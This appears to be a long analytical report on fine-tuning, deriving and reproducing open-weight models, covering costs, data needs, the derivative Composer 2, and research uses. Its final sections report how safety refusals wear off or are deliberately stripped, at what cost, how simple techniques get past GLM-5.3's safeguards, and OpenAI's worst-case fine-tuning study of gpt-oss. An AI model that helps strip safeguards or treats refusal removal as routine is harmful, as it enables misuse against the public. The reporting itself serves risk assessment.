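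Small models are cheaper to train on rented hardware than on Tinker. Huynh assumes that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, can train an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens an hour with LoRA. At $1.30 an hour, this comes to 9 cents per million tokens. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips, so the assumption deserves checking. By the 4-FLOP rule, that speed requires 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the A100's peak. This is achievable, but less conservative than Huynh says. Even if the chip sat idle three-quarters of the time, renting it would be slightly cheaper than using Tinker for this model. For models that need several connected servers, Huynh recommends Tinker.

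Tinker's customers can download their adapter or a merged model and run it wherever they like. They can't use the service for full fine-tuning or for training on very large datasets, where LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning.

### How much data it takes

At these prices, preparing the examples can easily cost more than the training. The best-known evidence on how few are enough comes from *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, which had not been trained for conversation, on 1,000 examples, taking most from online forums and writing 250 themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases. It did poorly in longer conversations, but adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies there from 45 to 76 percent.

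There were few examples because people had chosen them carefully, which is expensive. A law firm has an advantage because its files already contain thousands of documents in the right style, but it still has to remove client names, discard the bad drafts and write an instruction for each document.

More typical projects use a few thousand examples. Huynh cites a tutorial in which training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples for four epochs used about $25 of Tinker credit, including failed runs. ScrappyLabs' *Scrappy Tools*, a small vendor's account of its own models, describes training two Qwen3.5 models with QLoRA on 1,642 examples, half on using software tools and half on reasoning. The work took about seven hours and cost about $15. The 2-billion-parameter model improved a great deal. Stronger models have less room to improve and need better data, and the vendor concluded that the examples had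 added "more noise than signal" to the 9-billion-parameter model.

The training method also affects how much a model improves from the same examples. In a test reported by Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42.9 percent of tool-use tasks right before training and 63.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. It got 70.6 percent right with a method from MIT researchers that trains the model on its own responses, using the demonstrations as a guide.

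For reinforcement learning, the user needs tasks and a reliable way to score the model's attempts, but not finished examples. This suits someone who can recognise a good result but doesn't have thousands of them, though some results, such as a well-drafted contract, are hard to score automatically.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model gets one score for a whole attempt, which Thinking Machines Lab counts as roughly one bit of information, whereas in supervised fine-tuning every token of an example carries information. One of the lab's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn. Even a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, has room for that, and it matched full fine-tuning. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the practitioner kalomaze likewise regards the density of the learning signal as the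 main limit on what LoRA can do.

So reinforcement learning needs a small adapter and a lot of generated text. If each of those 320,000 attempts ran to 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 320 million tokens. At November's prices for Inkling 2 Small, $1 per million tokens for generation and $1.50 for training, that would cost $800, compared with $15 for the law firm's supervised job. Attempts at agent tasks are much longer. When Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Inkling 2 Small itself, the median attempt took eight minutes and the slowest one percent took at least four hours, according to 智东西.

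In the same report's investment-analysis test, the company trained several models on questions about public earnings calls, using identical data and methods. Inkling 2 Small took 75 steps to reach the level that Inkling-Small reached in 200. A new open-weight release can therefore make fine-tuning cheaper even for people whose data and skills have not changed.

### Skill, and what AI agents can take over

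In 2023, Seger and colleagues considered a graduate course in machine learning sufficient preparation for fine-tuning a model. Such a course would have covered writing the training program, splitting a model across several chips, choosing settings and recognising when a run has gone wrong. Services such as Tinker now manage the chips for users and publish worked examples for common kinds of training. Tinker's collection includes instructions for coding agents.

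In a launch demonstration, Inkling trained itself to avoid the letter "e", which shows how much of the work an agent can do once people have chosen the goal. The job ran for three epochs of 32 batches each, or 96 steps, and the whole process took about 27 minutes.

The code that Thinking Machines Lab published shows that the task was about as easy as a fine-tuning task can be. Inkling produced its own training examples by following an instruction to avoid the letter "e", so the fine-tuning only had to make it always do this without the instruction. One line of code checked the answers, giving 0 to any text with an "e" and 10 to any text without one, so even an empty answer would get 10. The final message reports that the model had improved, but it doesn't show how often the letter still appeared or whether the answers were any good. The law firm would not be able to check the quality of a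 contract with a test this simple.

A harder case came with Inkling 2 Small in November. According to 智东西, the company gave the model 12 hours and a $500 Tinker budget to train Qwen3.5-4B to forecast series of numbers such as temperatures and Wikipedia page views. Inkling 2 Small wrote an evaluation and prepared the data. It found that eight forecasts meant to be independent had all used the same random seed, and corrected this. Reinforcement learning made the forecasts overconfident and less accurate, so the agent abandoned it, added more recent data and went back to supervised training. It finished in 4 hours and 17 minutes and spent $426. The new model's error was about 15 percent lower than before on data from August and September that had not been used in training.

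Seger and colleagues thought practical experience would help with problems like the seed mistake and the failed attempt at reinforcement learning. A novice might well have missed both. But the company selected this example, and the comparison is with Qwen3.5-4B before training, so it is unclear how an experienced engineer would have done with the same $500. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents train other models, the scores that Thinking Machines Lab collected for four open-weight models ranged from 30.5 to 36.8 percent. Agents can evidently run a routine job and sometimes repair a faulty one, but they do not yet train models reliably.

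The user still has to know what a good result looks like. An agent can write an evaluation, but if the evaluation measures the wrong thing, training will improve the wrong thing. For most users, recognizing a good result takes knowledge of their own field, such as the legal knowledge a law firm already has, rather than knowledge of machine learning.

### Whether fine-tuning can add new knowledge

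Many practitioners hold that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining and is a poor way to teach it anything new. *LIMA*, by Zhou and colleagues, presents a strong version of this view, suggesting that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. If that were generally true, fine-tuning a released model could change its manner but add little to its abilities.

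The success of small datasets is good evidence for part of this view. A thousand examples can't contain the grammar, facts and reasoning needed to answer other questions well, so the model must have had those already. Reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion because it also gives a model little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, this is less than a megabyte. That is too little to hold many facts about the world, but it may be enough to make the model use good methods of reasoning more often and bad ones less often.

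Researchers also had trouble teaching models new facts directly. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by whether a Google model already knew them, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about them. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. The researchers suggested that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things its existing knowledge doesn't support. Berglund and colleagues had found in 2023 that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required knowing "B is A", so a model learns much less from a single sentence than a person would.

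These studies used small datasets in which each fact appeared in only one or a few forms. Pretraining uses the same algorithm and successfully teaches facts, so the difference must come largely from the data. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens, that Meta's Llama 3 8B did not know well. Further training on the original texts did not help the model answer questions about them from memory. The researchers then had another model write 455 million tokens about the people, places and ideas in the texts and how they were connected. Training Llama on this new text raised its accuracy from 39 to 56 percent. The new text added few facts, but it presented those in the originals in many different ways, as the web does with well-known facts.

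Whether training adds skills is harder to judge, because it is difficult to prove that a model lacked one. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable. Their trained models solved more problems on the first try, but with hundreds of tries the original models solved as many or more. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve problems the original never did. The two findings are compatible if short training mainly selects among skills a model already has and longer training builds on them.

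The popular claim therefore describes small-scale fine-tuning fairly well, but not the full range of what is possible with the weights. A thousand good examples may be enough to change a model's tone or format, or to make it use an existing skill more consistently. Teaching it a new body of facts requires many restatements of each one, and it may be simpler to put the relevant documents into the model's input. Even so, teaching new facts takes far less compute than pretraining. Training Inkling with LoRA on one pass over 455 million tokens would take about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 150,000 times less than its original training, although a dataset of that size begins to strain the capacity of a low-rank adapter.

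## Building and reproducing models from released weights

Fine-tuning turns a released model into a new one, which its owner can also publish. "Reproducing" a model can mean making a new model this way, copying the original files, or repeating the original training. How much the released weights help depends on which of these someone wants to do.

| Meaning of "reproduce" | What it takes | What the released weights contribute | Result |
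|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | A connection and storage | Everything | The identical model |
| Make a derivative | The weights and usually some data and training | The starting point | A changed model |
| Train it again from scratch | The training data, the training code and the full compute | Nothing to the training run, but something to compare the result with | A similar model with different weights |

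### Copying

A copy of the weight files is the same model the developer released. Hugging Face lists a checksum for every large file, which is a 64-character code calculated from the file's contents with a standard formula. Changing a single bit changes the code, so anyone who downloads Inkling can confirm that the copy is complete and unaltered. The 16-bit version just fits on a two-terabyte drive, and making another copy takes a second drive and a few hours.

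A developer can't recall weights once others have copied them. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices over copies of the weights, but people kept sharing them through file-sharing networks, which have no central operator to remove them. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permissions irrevocably, so it would have no legal grounds for such a notice. If the company deleted its Hugging Face page, Unsloth's quantized versions of Inkling would still be available from Unsloth's page.

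The permanence of released weights is an advantage for research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that developers of closed models retire old versions, so nobody can repeat experiments that used them. A researcher who has kept the weights can run the same test on the same model ten years later. But a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a released model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

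### How many derivative models there are

A derivative model is made by changing or combining released weights. Hugging Face sorts derivatives into fine-tuned models, adapters (such as the small files that LoRA produces), merges and quantized versions. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. In a report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site. Many of the others may be on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but Alibaba's statement did not include its counting method.

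Google's models had the second-most derivatives on Hugging Face, with 82,506. The report put Qwen's total at 2.6 times that of all Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. From January to July 2026, people added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. That is roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in seven months, or more than a quarter of all Qwen derivatives.

These totals overstate the amount of new work. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, which mostly repackages other developers' models, many of them from the Qwen family, in smaller or more convenient formats. The totals also count rarely used models the same as popular ones, although 1.5 percent of all repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore counts only derivatives with more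 than five downloads. Qwen's share still grew throughout 2025 by this measure, and fine-tuning became more concentrated on the models of five developers: Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

The totals also leave out unpublished derivatives, including some of the most valuable ones. For example, a company that fine-tunes Inkling on its own contracts has no reason to upload the result.

### Continued pretraining, merging and distillation

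Continued pretraining trains a model on a large amount of new text, as pretraining does, but starts from released weights instead of random numbers. It usually changes all or most of the weights, so it needs about as much memory as full fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues note that no particular amount of data separates it from fine-tuning. Developers use it to add a whole body of knowledge, such as a language or a field of medicine. The amount of new data can be very large. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it built the model by training its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The main danger is that the model loses older abilities, because training reduces the error only on the text it uses. Developers usually mix in some general material to help preserve them.

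Merging combines models by arithmetic, without any training. The simplest method averages each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in another. A more flexible method adds the changes made by fine-tuning to the original weights: W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀), where W₀ is the original model, W₁ and W₂ are two fine-tuned versions, and a and b set the strength of each change. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in a version trained on contracts and 0.47 in a version trained on Estonian, setting a and b to 1 gives a merged weight of 0.53. This can work because both versions started from the same weights and moved only slightly, so each position still has much the same function in both. Averaging two models trained from different random starting points generally produces nonsense because their positions don't correspond in this way. Changes can conflict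 even between related versions, so people try several settings and test the results. In one of the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers merged a general model with a biology model and, with some fine-tuning, matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical tests.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In black-box distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text as it would from examples written by people. White-box distillation uses information from inside the teacher, usually its probabilities for every possible next token. The error at each position is then −Σ p(i) ln q(i), where p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i and q(i) is the student's. If the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and "large" 0.4, the student learns from a single position that both words fit, even though the teacher's text would contain only one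 of them. White-box distillation generally requires the teacher's weights, because commercial APIs return few or none of these probabilities. Hugging Face suggests using Inkling as a teacher for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with a method that works even when the two models have different tokenizers. Nvidia researchers combined distillation with pruning, the removal of less useful weights, to shrink a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion.

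### What researchers do with weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles wrote their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024). For each family they collected up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights, though 16 of these were duplicates. The researchers sorted the uses into categories, then did the same for about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3.

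| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compression, including quantization and white-box distillation | 27% | No |
| Other modifications, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
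| Testing hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Five of the eight kinds of use required access to the weights. The papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 all prompted the models, which means sending them text and studying the answers. None fine-tuned those models, but a separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned older GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

The study is good evidence of the range of research that weights make possible, but weaker evidence of how much. The researchers left out papers whose experiments only prompted an open-weight model, so the percentages do not show how often people with access to weights make real use of them. The "no" entries also depend partly on what companies choose to sell. OpenAI's fine-tuning service limited each upload to 512 megabytes and showed customers only a few training measurements. Tinker gives customers much more control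 without handing them the base model, so a closed developer could do the same. But Miller and colleagues expect such companies to keep access limited to protect their intellectual property.

Nearly 90 percent of the papers had authors at universities, and about half had authors at companies. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they could run on one or a few graphics chips. Academic use of open weights has therefore depended mainly on models far smaller than Inkling.

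In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a way of calculating attention that needs less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample adopted the method. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry questions, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

Other researchers have used continued pretraining for languages that developers had neglected. The CSET sample includes versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 trained further in Spanish and Chinese, respectively. The benefit is larger for a language with little written text. In 2024, Etxaniz and colleagues made Latxa, a family of models for Basque, by training Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, along with some English to limit forgetting. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 480 times as many. The Basque text alone would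 have been enough for a model with about 210 million parameters, by the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, while the largest Latxa model has 70 billion. That model was competitive with GPT-4 Turbo in tests of Basque proficiency, though it did worse in reading comprehension and on questions requiring extensive knowledge.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Composer 2, a coding model launched on 19 March 2026 by the American programming-tool company Cursor, is one of the largest known commercial derivatives. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, the launch post did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The next day, after users had noticed, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base model, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's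 co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", Dataconomy reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting service Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained its model from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they tracked a program's state. It first continued the pretraining on a dataset of mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product, and updated all the weights instead of training an adapter.

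Cursor also used a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to study how continued pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Because the weights were already available, Cursor didn't have to train a small test model from scratch.

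The amount of compute involved can be estimated from Robinson's figure. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then added about 15 trillion for K2.5. By the 6 × N × D rule, this comes to

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added three times as much, about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimate for Inkling's entire pretraining. Robinson did not explain how he counted. If he meant chip time, Cursor's share of the operations would be smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

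For an ambitious derivative like this one, pretraining is no longer the largest cost. The release still saved Cursor about $11 million in chip time for the base model, on the same assumptions that gave $21 million for Inkling. It also spared Cursor the experiments, the data collection and the risk of a failed run. The law firm, which adds a few dollars' worth of computation to Inkling, depends on the released model far more than Cursor does.

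The extra training may also have given Composer 2 new abilities. Cursor measured the model's average and best scores over repeated attempts at a task. If reinforcement learning only made existing skills more reliable, the average should rise while the best score stayed about the same. Both rose throughout the training. Cursor used its own evaluation tasks, but the result fits the view that long training on varied tasks can enable a model to do things it couldn't do before.

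Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 weights for its next model, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announced that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceX finished buying Cursor in August 2026. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor had told two US House committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor built a competitive product and the systems to train it before it had a large base model of its own.

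### Training again from scratch

Released weights don't help anyone repeat the original training, which starts from random weights. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, but nobody can recover the list of training documents or their order from its weights.

A few developers publish everything that retraining requires. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the training data, the code and snapshots of the weights from different points in training. One of them, OLMo 2 32B from March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Repeating its pretraining would take

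6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 800,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed for Inkling. At October's transaction price, that would cost $2.2 million. Full openness removes the legal and technical obstacles to retraining, but the bill for the chips remains.

The new model would not be identical either. Rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers, as it does when people run a model, and the tiny differences grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps. A careful repetition should produce a model that scores about the same on tests but has different weights and sometimes gives different answers. Like repeating a laboratory experiment, repeating a training run tests whether the method gives the reported result.

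Few people want to repeat a whole training run. Someone who suspects that OLMo did well on a test because it had seen the questions can search the training data for them. Someone who wants to know what a collection of mathematics texts contributed can start from a late snapshot, train with and without those texts, and compare the two models at a small fraction of the cost of a full run. Miller and colleagues note that open training data allows deeper study of how a model acquires its strengths and biases, and that none of the eight model families in their sample came with it. Without Inkling's training data, a researcher can study how the finished model works but can only guess which documents made it work that way.

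### What a release gives rival developers

Developers also learn from each other's releases when they train new models. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch but acknowledged that the design of its expert layers largely follows DeepSeek-V3. In both models, each of these layers has a router that selects from 256 experts. Inkling's router selects six and always adds two shared experts, while DeepSeek-V3's selects eight and adds one.

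Inkling also uses DeepSeek's method for spreading tokens more evenly among the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others hardly learn anything, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier models added a penalty for uneven use to the training error, which could interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses among them. The training program lowers this number for experts that receive too many tokens and raises it for those that receive too few.

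DeepSeek had explained the method in a technical report, so Thinking Machines Lab did not need the weights for this. The report would have been nearly as useful if the weights had stayed private, although the weights let outsiders check that a model with this design performed as well as DeepSeek reported. A developer that wants people to run its model themselves also has to disclose the architecture, whereas closed developers often keep theirs secret. Open-weight releases therefore spread designs mainly because they come with documentation.

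Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models generated Inkling's first post-training examples. Starting with such examples helps the later reinforcement learning, which needs at least occasional successes to reward. If a model solves a kind of task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of any success in a group of 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^32, or 0.3 percent. The model would learn nothing from almost every group, because all the attempts in it would fail. If the examples first raise the success rate to 10 percent, 97 percent of the groups contain at least one success.

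Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, says DeepSeek's design and Kimi's data are a big reason Inkling was ready so quickly. They probably did save time, because Inkling's developer did not have to write the first training examples itself or test as many designs. But it still had to do the pretraining and reinforcement learning, which took far more compute than training on those examples. Nobody has measured how much longer the work would have taken without the Chinese models.

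This use of Kimi K2.5 didn't strictly require open weights either, since the examples were text and Moonshot AI sells access to the model through an API. Developers have long trained models on the outputs of closed ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples and used them to fine-tune LLaMA into Alpaca, an early assistant. Miller and colleagues describe another group that prompted GPT-4 to produce more than a million ratings and comments on model answers, as training data for aligning other models with human preferences. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

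Open weights still make distillation easier. OpenAI and other closed developers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and they can close the accounts of those who do. A developer with the weights of a permissively licensed model can generate as much text as its chips allow, without asking anyone. It can also record the model's complete reasoning, which closed services often hide or summarise, and use its full output probabilities for white-box distillation. For an established American company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, the licence's permission may matter more than the technical advantages.

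Models like Composer 2 depend most on released weights. Cursor could have paid for text generated by a closed model, but no API would have let it change all the weights of a trillion-parameter network.

### The falling cost of matching an older model

The advantage that a release gives to rivals shrinks over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model t years after its release is C / 6^t, where C is the original amount. For Inkling, with chip prices held constant, this gives:

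| Years after release | Compute to match Inkling | Cost of the final pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $21 million |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.5 million |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $580,000 |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP | $97,000 |

Seger and colleagues discussed the historical example of GPT-3 in 2023. An outside estimate put the cost of training it in 2020 at $4.6 million. In 2022, the company MosaicML calculated that it could train a model of the same quality for about $450,000. OpenAI had trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, while MosaicML planned to train one with 30 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, MosaicML's model would need slightly more than a third of the compute. Cheaper computing and more efficient training software account for the rest of the tenfold drop in cost.

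The table is probably too optimistic for a newcomer. The estimate of sixfold progress describes the field as a whole, and a group benefits from that progress only if it knows the newer methods and can carry them out. The costs also leave out experiments and failed runs. Some of the progress comes from openly published methods and from training data that stronger models generated. If developers stopped releasing weights and papers, others would probably catch up more slowly.

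With those reservations, the same formula roughly estimates how much earlier a release gives a group access to a model. A group with $1 million for the final training run would have to wait about 1.7 years before it could match Inkling by itself. A group with $100,000 would have to wait about three years, and newer models would probably be available to download by then. A company that could already afford to train such a model saves only the time and money that the work would have taken.

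## Modifying released models for harmful use

If a released model can do a harmful task but refuses, a person who wants to misuse it only has to remove the refusals. This takes little money or skill, and people sometimes do it by accident. Training a model to do a dangerous task that it can't already do takes specialised data, skilled people and a model that is already strong in the field.

### How refusals wear off

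Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse, even when nobody intends it. A typical fine-tuning dataset contains helpful answers and no refusals, so the training does nothing to preserve refusals. They are also a shallow feature of the model. Thinking Machines Lab cites research that found them concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo specifically to remove its refusals cost less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the requests.

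He and colleagues found in 2024 that the accidental damage depends heavily on the data. After training on 100 harmless examples, Llama 2 complied with less than 20 to more than 70 percent of harmful requests, depending on which examples were used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, still listed this effect among the accident risks of open models in November. A law firm that trains Inkling on its contracts therefore can't assume that the new model refuses everything the original refused, and has to test it again.

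Closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same problem, but the operator of a fine-tuning service can test a customer's model before running it. If someone downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, that test happens only if they run it themselves.

Deliberately removing a model's refusals is more thorough, and it can leave the model's other abilities intact. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing the original in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that the altered model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its scores on tests such as GPQA. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for a much larger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at about $1,200, enough to rent a server with eight H200s for 33 hours at the median price for November.

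The Anthropic study Vonk was summarising, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a compatible conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 resisted deceptive prompts somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

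### Modified models on Hugging Face

People who don't want to remove refusals themselves can download a model from someone who has. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a security researcher counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November, so the tagged models make up about 0.2 percent of the total.

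The count is only a rough measure of how many modified models exist. It misses models without the tags, and one modified model can appear several times in different sizes and formats. It also doesn't measure how well the removal worked. One publisher says that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, but this figure comes from the publisher's own tests.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break them, because its publisher may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar advertising remained, including one whose creators said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did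 not answer questions about why it had removed only that one version.

Opinions differ on how much these copies matter. The developer of a program that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but saw a large difference between that and offering the result to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, felt "a bit torn". Legitimate users include security professionals whose work resembles an attack and researchers who need to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

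### Evidence of real harm

The clearest evidence of harm from modified open models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, reported in October 2023 that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Most of these were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The charity found that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make the images and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

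In 2024, the foundation described offenders who had fine-tuned image models on pictures of real victims and shared the resulting models, so that others could make new images of the same children. Fine-tuning added an ability the original models lacked, which was to reproduce those children's likenesses. It took only a few pictures because the models could already generate images of people. The foundation counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These counts include videos from any source, so they don't show how many were made with open models.

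People who download models can also be victims. The scan described by Faisal found malicious files in five of the 3.27 million repositories, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times. In the largest case, an account uploaded two "uncensored" models in late November with a hidden Windows program that would give an intruder control of the computer.

The evidence of harm from cyberattacks is much thinner. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites an observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

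This weakens the case for an immediate emergency but doesn't rule one out. Investigators who find malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it, and attacks can go undetected for months. The developer of an open model also has no usage records to search. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic knew this because the group had used its service. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer might not have found out.

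### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The harm a model without refusals can do is limited by its abilities, so OpenAI also tried to find out how far an attacker could increase those of gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. A million dollars buys about 365,000 H100-hours at October's transaction price, and is more than 800 times the cost Vonk gives for removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

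Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the larger version of the model, gpt-oss-120b, separately for biology and for hacking. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained the biology version on specialist questions, including some from experts, with access to a web browser. They trained the hacking version on 264 security exercises from student competitions and similar sources.

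They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

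| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3; about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Below o3; level with the three open models, within the margin of error |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
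| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3; clearly above the other open models |

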